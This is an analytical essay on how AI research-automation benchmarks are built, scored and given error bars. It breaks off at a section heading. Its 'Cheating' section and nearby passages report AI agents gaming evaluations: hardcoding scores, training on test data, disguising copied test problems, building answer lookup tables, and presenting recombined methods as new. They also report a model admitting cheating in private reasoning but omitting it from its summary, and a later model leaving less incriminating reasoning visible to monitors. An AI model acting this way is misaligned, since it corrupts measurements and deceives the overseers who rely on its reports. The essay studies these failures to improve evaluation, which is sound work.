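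DeltaML-Bench has 48 tasks, each based on a paper published since January 2024. The agent receives the paper, its code repository, the dataset and the published score. In one task, the code forecasts readings from electrical transformers with an average error of 0.427, and the agent has to reduce that error. It may change the model, the training procedure or the settings. Reducing the error to 0.426 would count as a success.

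Because the bar for success is low, the score of the unmodified code matters. Before accepting a repository, reviewers spent 15 to 20 minutes checking that they could install it and start training, which is a weaker check than confirming that the code reaches its published score. If the unmodified code happened to produce an error of 0.425 on the test machine, an agent could succeed without improving anything, but if it produced 0.450, the agent would have to make up the difference first. The success rate therefore depends partly on how well each paper's result reproduces on a different machine.

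Moukpe and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 with a standard harness and with one called ARG, which explores several lines of work and can return to an earlier one when a change fails.

| Model and harness | Success rate, four 6-hour runs per task | Success rate, two 12-hour runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, standard | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| GPT-5, ARG | 33.9% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, standard | 24.5% | 22.9% |
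| Claude Sonnet 4, ARG | 30.2% | 19.8% |

Claude did better than GPT-5 with the standard harness, but GPT-5 did better with ARG. Longer runs made GPT-5 with ARG more reliable but gave it fewer tries, so it succeeded at least once on 27 tasks, compared with 30 for the shorter runs. Moukpe and colleagues' checks flagged 47.9% of Claude's 12-hour runs with the standard harness for cheating, such as writing the desired score directly into the code, but found no cheating with ARG. The researchers did not measure how often the checks were wrong, and they warn against concluding that ARG prevents cheating in general.

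Most of the improvement came from a few tasks. In each combination of model, harness and time limit, the five best tasks accounted for between 58% and 98% of the total gain, and in six of the eight combinations the median task showed no gain. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports a similar pattern for newer models on 20 scientific benchmarks, measured against baselines that the researchers reran. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest average improvement, 10.4%, but three benchmarks accounted for more than half of it, and the average on the other 17 was about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly lower average, 9.6%, but was the best agent on more benchmarks than Opus.

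MLS-Bench has 140 tasks in 12 fields, including language models, robotics and computer vision. Each task concerns one component of a machine-learning system, such as the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting a model during training. The agent receives complete code for at least three strong human methods, among them the best that the builders could reproduce, and has to invent a better one. Lyu and colleagues block the easier ways to raise the score:

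- The agent can edit only the part of the code that contains the component, and it cannot change shared settings such as the length of training.
- Its model cannot exceed a size limit. Without this limit, some agents beat the best human method merely by making the model bigger.
- The new method has to work in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes, and a failure in one pulls the whole score down.

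The builders also tested whether these restrictions left enough room for real methods. They rewrote each human method within the permitted part of the code and accepted the task only if the rewritten version matched the method's published performance. This check addresses the uncertain starting points in DeltaML-Bench.

On the benchmark's 100-point scale, the best human methods average 42.6. With up to three test runs per task, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9 and GPT-5.4 27.8. Their first test results were lower (28.1 for Claude), so experimenting helped. Claude still outscored the human methods in optimization and theory, by 50.1 to 41.3, and in robotics, by 45.6 to 41.7, though each of those fields has only about a dozen tasks.

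Lyu and colleagues also report that experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had been given and presented the result as new. Original mechanisms were rare, and agents usually gave no reason why they should work. In a separate experiment, agents were asked to tune existing methods instead of inventing new ones. The weaker models improved, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well either way. Not all current models, then, do better at tuning than at inventing, although some press coverage suggests that they do.

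Designing experiments was another weakness. On five tasks about training language models, the team let agents divide a fixed computing budget among trial runs of different sizes, as researchers do when a full-scale run requires a lot of computing. Only GPT-5.4 did better with this freedom. The others generally did worse, including Claude Opus 4.6, which used a lot of computing. Knowing which small experiment will be informative about a large one is a central research skill, but few tests built from past work measure it.

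GPT-5 succeeded in up to half of its DeltaML-Bench runs, while stronger models failed to match the best human methods on MLS-Bench. These results are compatible because the benchmarks make different demands. An agent can pass a DeltaML-Bench task by tuning one model for one dataset, and its result is compared with the score in a single paper. On MLS-Bench, its result is compared with the best of several methods, and it has to do well in several settings. A laboratory would benefit from either ability, but progress on DeltaML-Bench could come entirely from more thorough tuning.

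Developers have started to report MLS-Bench results when they release models. In August 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* that the release results for Kimi K2.7-Code, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max included a 30-task version of the benchmark. Scores were rising as stronger models joined the leaderboard, but they were still far below the maximum.

The table below compares the benchmarks. The limits for the original MLE-bench come from Garikaparthi and colleagues' survey of earlier tests.

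| Benchmark | Source | What the builders withhold | Number of items | Compute and time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | ICML papers from 2024 | The authors' code and the rubric | 20 papers | One A10 GPU for 12 hours in the main tests |
| MLE-bench | Kaggle competitions | Answers for the test data | 75 competitions | One GPU with 24 GB of memory for 24 hours |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Older competitions and new ones from 2025 and 2026 | Answers for the test data | 72 problems | Three leaderboard submissions; OpenAI gives no time limit |
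| ResearchGym | Conference papers from 2025 | The method that each paper proposed | 5 tasks with 39 sub-tasks | One A100 GPU for 12 hours, with 12 more for the best run on each task |
| DeltaML-Bench | Papers since 2024 and their code | Nothing from the paper or its code | 48 tasks | One H100 GPU for four 6-hour runs or two 12-hour runs |
| MLS-Bench | Established research questions and the best reproducible methods | No known method, but web search is off | 140 tasks | 20 actions and three test runs per task; about 705 H100-hours for the full set |

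## How attempts are scored

The builders of a benchmark also choose the rule that turns an agent's work into a number, and this choice can decide which of two agents looks better. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) compared their research agent of the same name with a rival called CobraAgent on 30 of the competitions in MLE-bench. After 24 hours, CobraAgent had won at least a bronze medal in 78.9% of its runs, against 72.2% for AIRA2. But AIRA2 had won gold in 41.1% of its runs, against 16.7% for CobraAgent, and its entries would on average have placed higher among the human contestants. The ranking of the two agents therefore depends on whether the scoring rule counts all medals or only golds. The comparison is poor evidence about which design is better, because AIRA2 used eight GPUs and CobraAgent used one.

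### Pass or fail, and partial credit

A pass-or-fail rule works well when only two outcomes matter, such as finding the cause of a bug or missing it. But many research results are a matter of degree, and the rule records only whether each result passed. As Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out, an agent that improves from the 5th percentile to the 55th in a hard competition wins no more medals than before. The rule also exaggerates progress near the passing threshold. If a model falls just short on 10 of 40 items and its successor does slightly better on each of them, the pass rate can rise by 25 percentage points.

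PaperBench gives partial credit. The judge marks each of the smallest requirements in the rubric tree as met or not met. Each higher level's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the root is the attempt's overall score. Suppose a paper has a main method with a weight of 2 and a side analysis with a weight of 1, and each has three equally weighted requirements: correct code, a completed run and matching results. An agent that writes correct code for both parts but runs nothing meets a third of the requirements in each, so it scores 33%. An agent that ignores the main method and fully reproduces the side analysis also scores 33%, although only this agent reproduced any results.

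The weights reflect each requirement's importance, not its difficulty, so a model can gain several points by meeting more of the easy requirements. Starace and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.48, between o1's scores on the full test and on Code-Dev, the version that grades only the code. Writing more correct code is therefore limited evidence that a model would reproduce more of a paper's results.

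### Share of a gap closed

OpenAI's test of speeding up the training of a small language model, which it calls NanoGPT, measures the share of the baseline's training time that the agent saves:

score = (baseline time − agent's time) ÷ baseline time, limited to between 0 and 1

An agent that saves no time scores 0. A score of 1 would require training the model in zero seconds, which OpenAI calls "practically impossible". The best human solution scores 0.7238, which means it trains the model about 3.6 times as fast as the baseline.

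If the baseline takes 100 minutes, a gain of two points means something different at each end of the scale:

| Change in score | Change in training time | Cut in the remaining time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.12 | 90 to 88 minutes | 2% |
| 0.70 to 0.72 | 30 to 28 minutes | 7% |
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 10 to 8 minutes | 20% |

Later points are harder to get because improvements in speed often reduce training time by a fixed proportion. For example, a trick that cuts training time by a tenth gains ten points if it shortens a 100-minute run to 90 minutes, but only three if it shortens a 30-minute run to 27. Smaller gains from one model to the next near the human record therefore don't necessarily mean that progress has slowed.

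OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra both describe the human solution as the current best. The GPT-5.6 card links to a November 2024 run log from a public collection of speed records for this kind of training. If that run is the human solution, OpenAI is comparing its 2026 models with a record more than a year and a half old.

Another of OpenAI's tests, PostTrainBench Lite, concerns post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions. The agent gets a small open base model, one H100 GPU and five hours, and has to raise the model's score on a given benchmark, such as school maths problems. There are 12 pairings of model and benchmark. The yardstick is an instruction-tuned model, meaning one that has already been through post-training:

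score = (agent's model − base model) ÷ (instruction-tuned model − base model), limited to between 0 and 1

If the base model gets 20% on the benchmark and the instruction-tuned model 80%, an agent that reaches 50% scores 0.5. An agent that reaches 80% or more scores 1.

This cap already matters. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the full version of the test, reports that an agent trained a model called SmolLM3-3B to 91% on a benchmark of function calling, in which a model has to write correct commands for other software. The version post-trained by Hugging Face, the company behind SmolLM3, gets 84%. OpenAI's shorter test includes the same pairing, and both results would score 1 there. The cap is partly justified because Hugging Face was building a general assistant while the agent was training the model for a single benchmark, so the extra seven points don't show that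 the agent is better at post-training overall. But as models improve, more of the 12 pairings will reach the cap, and further gains on those pairings won't raise the average.

The share of the gap an agent closes depends on the baseline used. In the full test (28 pairings, ten hours), Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, with a weighted average of 23.2%. The untrained base models averaged 7.5% and the official instruction-tuned ones 51.1%, so the agent closed 36% of the gap between them. However, base models often fail because they give answers in the wrong format. When Rank and colleagues put a few solved examples in the prompt, the base models averaged 18.1% without any training. From that baseline, the agent closed only 15% of the gap.

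On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, the models that Claude Opus 4.6 trained averaged 25.5%, about what random guessing would achieve. They still closed 61% of the gap between the base models, which averaged 8.5%, and the official ones, which averaged 36.2%. Most of that gap reflected the ability to give an answer in the right format.

RSI Bench, which the data company Scale AI released on 2 December 2026, measures progress towards a theoretical maximum instead of an existing model. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. About 60 AI researchers contributed its 45 tasks, which cover ten areas of AI R&D, from choosing training data to making models cheaper to run. The baseline on each task counts as 0 and the best possible result, such as perfect accuracy, counts as 100 (Yi and Gosai, 2026, *Introducing RSI Bench*). In one task the baseline solves 11% of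 the problems. An agent that solves 74% gains 63 of the 89 available points and closes 71% of the gap.

Averaged over all tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra closed 29.7% of the gap and Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4%. This difference has to be judged against the error bars discussed later. On pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of text, no model closed more than 6.2% of the gap on average.

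Yi and Gosai conclude from these results that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet". The weak pre-training scores fit that conclusion, but they may be low partly because of the scoring scale. One of the paper's examples of a best possible score is zero loss, where loss measures a model's prediction error. No language model can reach that on ordinary text, because text is never fully predictable. If an agent cut the loss from 3.3 to 3.1, a substantial improvement in pre-training, it would close only 6% of the gap to zero. If the lowest achievable loss were 3.0, the same cut would close 67% of the achievable gap. Yi and Gosai acknowledge that the theoretical best is not always achievable, but they do not estimate the best achievable score.

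RSI Bench also gives a negative score, down to −100, to an agent that makes the baseline worse, whereas OpenAI's formulas turn anything below the baseline into 0. Three attempts worth 50, 50 and −100 therefore average 0 on RSI Bench and 33 under OpenAI's rule, which makes an unreliable agent look better than it is. However, RSI Bench oddly scores an invalid submission as 0, which is higher than the score for a valid one that makes the baseline worse.

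### Comparison with human experts

A score of 29.7% would be easier to interpret if an expert had attempted the same tasks with the same GPUs and time limits, but Yi and Gosai report no human scores. Wijk and colleagues built RE-Bench around that comparison in 2024. Both agents and human experts attempt its seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research engineering. On most of them, the agent can run a scoring function to see how good its current solution is. When both get equal time, the result shows whether the agent achieved more or less than an expert.

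Whether a model or a human expert scores higher depends on how many hours they are given. In RE-Bench, agents were ahead of people early on but fell behind over longer periods. Starace and colleagues saw the same pattern in PaperBench. A claim that a model "matches human experts" therefore needs to include the time limit, and a benchmark with a short limit will favor the model. Even when the time is equal, a model's run may cost much less or much more than the expert's work.

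### Percentile ranks and logarithmic scales

A percentile rank compares an attempt with many others instead of a single reference. Hambardzumyan and colleagues calculate it as 100 × (N − R) ÷ (N − 1), where N is the number of entries and R is the agent's place. First place gives 100, last place gives 0, and 101st place out of 1,001 gives 90. The rank can show progress below the medal thresholds, but it ignores how far apart the entries' scores are. Where hundreds of contestants have nearly the same error, a tiny improvement can move an agent ahead of all of them, while a much larger improvement near the top might gain it only two places.

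In MLE-Bench Revised, the field consists of AI solutions that OpenAI generated with a harness that spends extra computing power on each problem. The model under test works without this harness. A score of 50 means that the model did as well as the middle of a group of strong AI solutions. OpenAI does not say which model generated them. If it regenerated the field with a better model, every score would fall even though the tested models had not changed. Once a model beats the whole field, further improvement cannot raise its score.

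AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent machine-learning papers, has a logarithmic scale. On this scale, each halving of the remaining error counts equally. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, give the formula. It first converts each result *s* with a function φ:

φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − best possible result|

It then places the agent between the worst result that any agent obtained and the best published result at the time of the benchmark's release:

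score = (φ(agent) − φ(worst)) ÷ (φ(published best) − φ(worst))

The table shows what four accuracies on an invented task would score under five rules. In this task, the worst agent, which also serves as the baseline, has an accuracy of 50%, and the best published method has 90%. The last rule, from MLS-Bench, uses a nonlinear scale on which the reference method gets 0.5 and a perfect result gets 1.

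| Accuracy | Pass if it matches the published best | Gap to published best, capped (as in PostTrainBench Lite) | Gap to perfection (as in RSI Bench) | Logarithmic (AIRS-Bench) | Curved (MLS-Bench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Fail | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| 90% | Pass | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 95% | Pass | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.43 | 0.72 |
| 99% | Pass | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2.43 | 0.94 |

Going from 90% to 99% adds nothing to the score under the first two rules and 0.18 in RSI Bench, but it adds 1.43 in AIRS-Bench, more than going from 50% to 90% does there. There is a good argument for the logarithmic scale, because removing nine-tenths of the remaining errors is usually much harder than making the early progress. It would also solve the problem with NanoGPT, since every 10% cut in training time would add the same amount to the score.

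However, the formula gives a perfect result an infinite score, because its error is zero, so the benchmark needs a special rule for that case. The score's zero point also depends on the worst agent tested. If somebody tested an even worse agent, with 20% accuracy, the score for 80% accuracy would rise from 0.57 to 0.67.

Average scores on this scale are hard to interpret in concrete terms. Foster and colleagues gave a research agent a second model that predicts which experiments are worth running, and the agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711. It rose to 0.729 when the second model could also run small pilot experiments. On the invented task above, the first gain, 0.027, would mean removing about 4% of the remaining errors, but that percentage would change if the task had a different worst agent or published best.

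### Errors by AI judges

All these formulas depend on the result going into them being correct. A program can measure training time or accuracy, but the judge of a PaperBench submission has to decide whether code does what a paper describes. Human graders needed tens of hours per paper, so Starace and colleagues used a language model instead and compared its marks with those of human graders. Their chosen judge, o3-mini, marked 83% of the requirements correctly. The larger o1 got 84% right but cost more than 12 times as much. The cheap GPT-4o-mini got 63% right, compared with 48% for random marking.

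A judge's errors can shrink a measured gain even when they don't favor any agent. Suppose the judge is wrong about 17% of the requirements, equally often for those an agent met and those it did not. If the agent met 20% of the requirements, the judge will accept 83% of those and wrongly accept 17% of the rest, for a reported score of about 30%. A better agent that met 40% would score about 43%, so a true gain of 20 points would be reported as about 13. Running more attempts would not help, because the judge would keep making the same kinds of mistake.

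Errors that vary between models are a bigger problem. The PaperBench judge reads only the ten files it ranks as most relevant, along with the paper and the rubric. If a new model writes neater code and more persuasive documentation than its predecessor, the judge may accept more of its failures, and the score would rise even if the new model reproduced no more results. People would have to grade a sample of each new model's submissions to rule this out, since a judge that was accurate on older models' work may be less accurate on the new one's.

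### Cheating

In PostTrainBench Lite, a language model also checks for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and any attempt it classifies as cheating scores 0. In the full version, such an attempt gets the base model's score, so it also earns no credit for improvement. A 0 can therefore come from an agent that could not do the task or from one that could have done it but cheated instead.

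A model that succeeds honestly in 60 attempts out of 100, fails honestly in 20 and cheats in 20 scores 60% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the testers discard the cheating attempts and 80% if they count them as successes. The choice of how to count cheating produced the huge spread in METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. In that case, discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it was not a neutral option.

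The penalty can greatly lower an agent's score on a single benchmark. Rank and colleagues report that their judge flagged 12 of 84 runs by Claude Opus 4.6, the agent with the highest overall score, and none by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second. Eight of the flagged runs were among Claude's 12 runs on HumanEval, a coding test. Two-thirds of its HumanEval runs therefore received the base model's score, so its average of 24.7% on that test is a poor guide to how well it could train a coding model if it followed the rules.

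Undetected cheating, by contrast, raises scores, and the increase can look exactly like a gain in ability. Suppose two models can each do half of a benchmark's tasks without cheating. Out of every 100 attempts, the older model cheats in 4 and the newer one in 20, always on tasks it would otherwise fail, and the judge catches half of the cheating. The older model scores 52% and the newer one 60%. Anyone who saw only the scores would conclude that the newer model was better at research, when it had only cheated more often. A gap could also appear if both models cheated equally often but the newer one hid it better.

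Some cheating is easy to spot. One agent in PostTrainBench loaded the GPQA questions as training data and wrote in a comment that it was repeating them to overfit. But Claude Opus 4.6 once disguised copied test problems by changing the function names. It also trained on a public dataset containing problems derived from HumanEval. Rank and colleagues warn that their judge may have missed some cases and wrongly flagged others.

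Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agent beat the best published result on 11 of the 20 AIRS-Bench tasks, but when they checked the code behind these wins by hand, they found only six free of problems. On a set of questions about financial reports, where the best published score was 78%, the agent scored 100% by downloading the answers and building a lookup table. In two of the five suspect wins, the agent had started from a public model already trained on a closely related task, which many engineers would consider a sensible choice. The number of real wins is therefore six or eight, depending on whether those two count.

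How much cheating a judge catches also depends on what it can read. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. OpenAI reports in the GPT-5.6 card that the model sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 did to get around the checks it expected. It often described its strategy as cheating in its private reasoning, then played this down or left it out in its summary for the user. A judge that read only the summary would have missed those cases.

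Reading a model's reasoning may also become a less effective way to catch cheating. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, but less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra may therefore cheat less often, but a judge that relies on the reasoning may catch a smaller share of the cheating that remains. These changes would move the benchmark score in opposite directions, and their net effect is unknown. OpenAI does not say whether the PostTrainBench Lite judge reads the model's reasoning or how often the judge is wrong.

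## The error bar on a single score

OpenAI reported a debugging score of 78.05% for GPT-6 Astra, or 32 of the 41 bugs. If the company repeated the exercise, from collecting bugs to grading answers, it would probably get a different number. Another 41 bugs from its records might be easier or harder, the model might find a cause on one attempt and miss it on the next, and the grader might reject a correct explanation. The score also depends on the harness and on the effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons.

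An error bar usually covers the choice of items, random variation between attempts, or both. It covers grading errors only in part. Random grading mistakes widen the bar because they add to the spread of results, but a grader that is too lenient raises the whole score, and the bar does not reflect that.

An ordinary error bar doesn't cover the test settings, which can matter more than anything else. On ARC-AGI-3, a test in which agents have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). On PostTrainBench Lite, OpenAI found that models sometimes did worse at higher effort because they optimised too narrowly for the evaluation. An ordinary error bar also doesn't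 cover mistakes in running a test. Nineteen days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test.

### The standard error of a pass rate

Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of n items, and p is the pass rate it would have over an unlimited supply of similar items. Each result is 1 or 0. A success, which has probability p, differs from the average by 1 − p. A failure, which has probability 1 − p, differs from it by p. The average squared difference, called the variance, is therefore

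p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

If the results are independent, their variances add, so the number of successes has a variance of n × p(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, and dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n². This leaves p(1 − p) ÷ n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is the square root:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

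Nobody knows p, so we use the observed score instead. For 32 of 41, the standard error is √(0.7805 × 0.2195 ÷ 41) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points. Averages of many results roughly follow a bell curve, on which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. The simple 95% confidence interval is therefore 78% plus or minus 12.7 points, or about 65% to 91%. Over many repetitions, 95% of the ranges computed this way would contain the true score. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of bugs, halving the width would take four times as many bugs, 164 instead of 41.

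This calculation assumes one attempt per bug, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of attempts in its text on the debugging test. If it averaged several attempts per bug, the 6.5-point figure is somewhat too high, because partial scores vary less than passes and failures with the same average.

The calculation also assumes that the 41 bugs are a random sample from a wider set of such bugs. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), who works at Anthropic, bases his advice on the same assumption. He treats a test's questions as draws from an unseen "super-population", because the aim is to learn about a skill rather than about those particular questions. He recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every score. The assumption is doubtful for OpenAI's test, because a bug can become an item only if the team established its cause and kept the records. The formula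 accounts for chance in which bugs were drawn, but not for any systematic difference between bugs that meet these conditions and those that don't.

### Small benchmarks and scores near zero

The bell curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies, is a good approximation for thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on small benchmarks in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models whose true pass rates they had set, then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time.

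The formula breaks down for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model fails all 20 items, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if it were certain that the model could never succeed. For a model that passes 38 of 41 items, the interval extends past 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every possible true pass rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score, with the standard error calculated from that possible rate. The standard error is 7.5 points at a true rate of 63% and 5.1 points at 88%, so both rates are about 1.96 standard errors from GPT-6 Astra's score of 78%. Its Wilson interval is therefore about 63% to 88%, which extends further below the score than above it.

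| Method | 95% interval for 32 of 41 | 95% interval for 0 of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 65% to 91% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 63% to 88% | 0% to 16% |
| Bayesian, with all pass rates equally likely beforehand | 63% to 88% | 0% to 16% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson) | 62% to 89% | 0% to 17% |

The exact interval uses the probability of each number of successes instead of a bell-curve approximation. Bowyer and colleagues consider it wider than necessary. The choice of method matters a great deal for a score of zero but hardly at all for the debugging score, where all four ranges are about 25 points wide.

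A safety team often needs only an upper limit, the highest pass rate that is plausible given the result. A model with a true pass rate of p fails 20 independent items in a row with probability (1 − p)²⁰, which drops to 5% when p is 13.9%. So after no successes on 20 items, the one-sided 95% upper bound is still about 14%.

The same reasoning applies to the lowest score on OPQA, OpenAI's retired 20-problem test. Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5* gives GPT-5.5's score as 1.7%, which would be 2 successes in 120 attempts if OpenAI made six per problem. Treating those attempts as 120 separate problems would put the upper limit at about 5%. But if the model could reliably solve 14% of all such problems and almost never solve the others, a sample of 20 would include none of the solvable ones about 5% of the time, and extra attempts at the same 20 would not reveal this. A cautious upper limit is therefore at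 least 14%. The true success rate could also be zero, because a grader that wrongly accepted one failed explanation in 60 would give a score of 1.7% to a model that had solved nothing.

### Why more attempts cannot replace more items

Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from the items and a part that comes from luck. With K attempts at each of n items,

variance of the score = (variance between items + average luck ÷ K) ÷ n

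"Variance between items" describes how much the model's true pass rate differs from one item to the next, and "average luck" is the variance of a single attempt around the item's own pass rate. Extra attempts shrink only the luck. In Miller's example, items range evenly from impossible to certain, so the average score is 50%, close to GPT-5.5's result on the debugging test. The variance between items is then 1/12 and the average luck is 1/6. For a test with 41 items, this gives the following standard errors:

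| Attempts per item | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 points |
| 2 | 6.4 points |
| 4 | 5.5 points |
| 6 | 5.2 points |
| Unlimited | 4.5 points |

A second attempt at each item reduces the standard error more than all the attempts after the fourth combined. One attempt at each of 82 items would give the same standard error as four attempts at each of 41, 5.5 points, with half as many attempts in total. But running an agent again is much easier than finding another 41 well-documented bugs.

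When a benchmark includes several attempts at each item, the standard error should be calculated from the spread of the items' average scores. Indeed's *Bootstrap confidence intervals for LLM evaluation* (2026), a post on the job site's engineering blog, explains that repeated outputs for one input are correlated, so they form a cluster. A common mistake is to count every attempt as a separate item. Six attempts at each of 41 bugs make 246 results, and the formula for a pass rate would then give a standard error of 3.2 points, which is lower than even unlimited attempts at the same 41 bugs could achieve.

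Making the model less random doesn't solve the problem either. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which the model's pass rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If the testers turn its randomness down to zero, the model always gives its preferred answer, so every pass rate becomes either 0 or 100%. This removes the variance from luck but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, and the total stays the same as it was with one attempt per question.

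*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls the two parts prediction noise and data noise. Testers can measure prediction noise directly by rerunning the same questions. They have to estimate data noise, which reruns don't capture, by assuming that the questions are a sample from a larger set.

### Thousands of requirements from 20 papers

PaperBench seems to escape these limits with its 8,316 requirements. But they come from only 20 papers, about 416 from each, and results from the same paper tend to rise and fall together, which statisticians call clustering. The standard correction divides the number of parts by a factor that depends on m, the number of parts per cluster, and on ρ, the correlation between parts of the same cluster:

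equivalent independent parts = total parts ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0, two results from the same paper are no more alike than results from different papers, and at a correlation of 1, an agent passes either every requirement in a paper or none. The table applies the correction to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 21%. The correlations are assumed, and the standard errors are rough because PaperBench weights its requirements unequally.

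| Assumed correlation within a paper | Equivalent independent parts | Standard error of a 21% score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,316 | 0.4 points |
| 0.1 | 196 | 2.9 points |
| 0.3 | 66 | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 20 | 9.1 points |

Even a weak correlation between requirements within a paper removes most of the apparent precision. Restoring it would take more papers, not more detailed rubrics. At a correlation of 0.1, doubling the number of requirements per paper would raise the equivalent number of independent parts only from 196 to 198. The ten-paper subset in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) therefore has about half as much information as the full test, or roughly 100 independent parts at that correlation.

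Measured correlations vary widely. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made by putting different names and numbers into templates, and found a correlation of 0.74 within a template. The score typically varied by 2.7 points between draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when the 100 problems came from 10 templates. On SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 coding tasks come from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within a project was 0.03. PaperBench probably lies between the two, since requirements for one paper share a method and a codebase but aren't copies of each other.

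Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the test results. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the clustered standard error was three times the naive one. The method works well with DROP's 588 passages, but Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that it does not work well with few clusters. Qiu saw the same with 10 templates. Intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true score in 51% of draws, and intervals from resampling whole templates contained it in 85%, still well short of 95%.

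Qiu solves this by taking the correlation from other data. On SWE-bench, results from ten earlier systems predicted to within 3% how much the spread would grow for a typical new system, provided the tasks came from at least two projects. Developers who have run PaperBench on several models could do the same. The simplest cautious choice is to give each paper one score and treat PaperBench as having 20 items. ResearchGym needs similar treatment, because its 39 sub-tasks come from five papers.

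### What published error bars cover

OpenAI's 2025 *o3 and o4-mini system card* gives 95% intervals calculated with a bootstrap. A computer redraws at random from the recorded attempts at each problem, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times. The interval spans the middle 95% of the recalculated scores. OpenAI warned that this method captures only the random variation between attempts, and that the intervals can be too narrow when a problem's pass rate is near 0% or 100%. For example, if a model fails all six attempts at a problem, every redraw also consists of six failures, so the problem adds nothing to the interval's width.

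For 2 successes in 120 attempts on OPQA, this bootstrap would give an interval from 0% to 3% or 4%, depending on whether both successes came from the same problem. The upper limit calculated above for a wider set of such problems is at least 14%.

OpenAI's later cards give less detail. The GPT-6 Astra card labels the brackets in a table of jailbreak tests as 95% confidence intervals, but its text on the debugging test gives no interval. The same is true of the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 cards. Readers can't infer the number of attempts from the label "pass@1", because the GPT-5.2 addendum describes one cybersecurity test as "pass@1 over 3 rollouts".

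The GPT-5.5 card does include margins from the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI reports that the model scored 90.5% ± 12.9% on the institute's expert-level cyber tasks with five attempts at each. These figures match 19 successes on 21 tasks and a 95% margin from the simple formula, dividing by 20 instead of 21. The institute therefore seems to have treated its tasks as a sample, which makes its error bars more informative than OpenAI's bootstrap. They also have the weakness that Bowyer and colleagues describe, since the range extends to 103%. A Wilson interval would be about 71% to 97%.

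The error bars in ResearchGym, by Garikaparthi and colleagues, span the lowest to the highest of three runs on each task. They are not 95% intervals. If the runs are independent, a fourth has only an even chance of landing between the lowest and highest of the first three. The bars also don't account for how much the results might vary with a different choice of five tasks. ResearchGym does give a 95% bootstrap band for the average of the agent's best runs, but Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are also unreliable for small samples.

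For RSI Bench, Yi and Gosai average three attempts at each of 45 tasks. They reran each baseline to measure its spread, but the text of their announcement gives no interval for the models' scores. Their employer, Scale Labs, does give a margin on a test of visual reasoning, where it lists Gemini 4 Argon at 55.40 ± 4.20. The size of the missing margin on RSI Bench depends on how much a model's results differ between tasks. If GPT-6.2 Astra's task averages had a standard deviation of 30 points, its score of 29.7% would have a standard error of 4.5 points and a 95% interval from about 21% to 38%.

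| Published result | What the error bar shows | Does it cover the choice of items? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini tests | 95% bootstrap over attempts | No |
| OpenAI's debugging test | No interval in the text | – |
| AI Security Institute's cyber tasks | 95% margin, judging by its size | Apparently |
| ResearchGym, individual tasks | Lowest and highest of three runs | No |
| RSI Bench | No interval in the text | – |

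### When the items are the whole population

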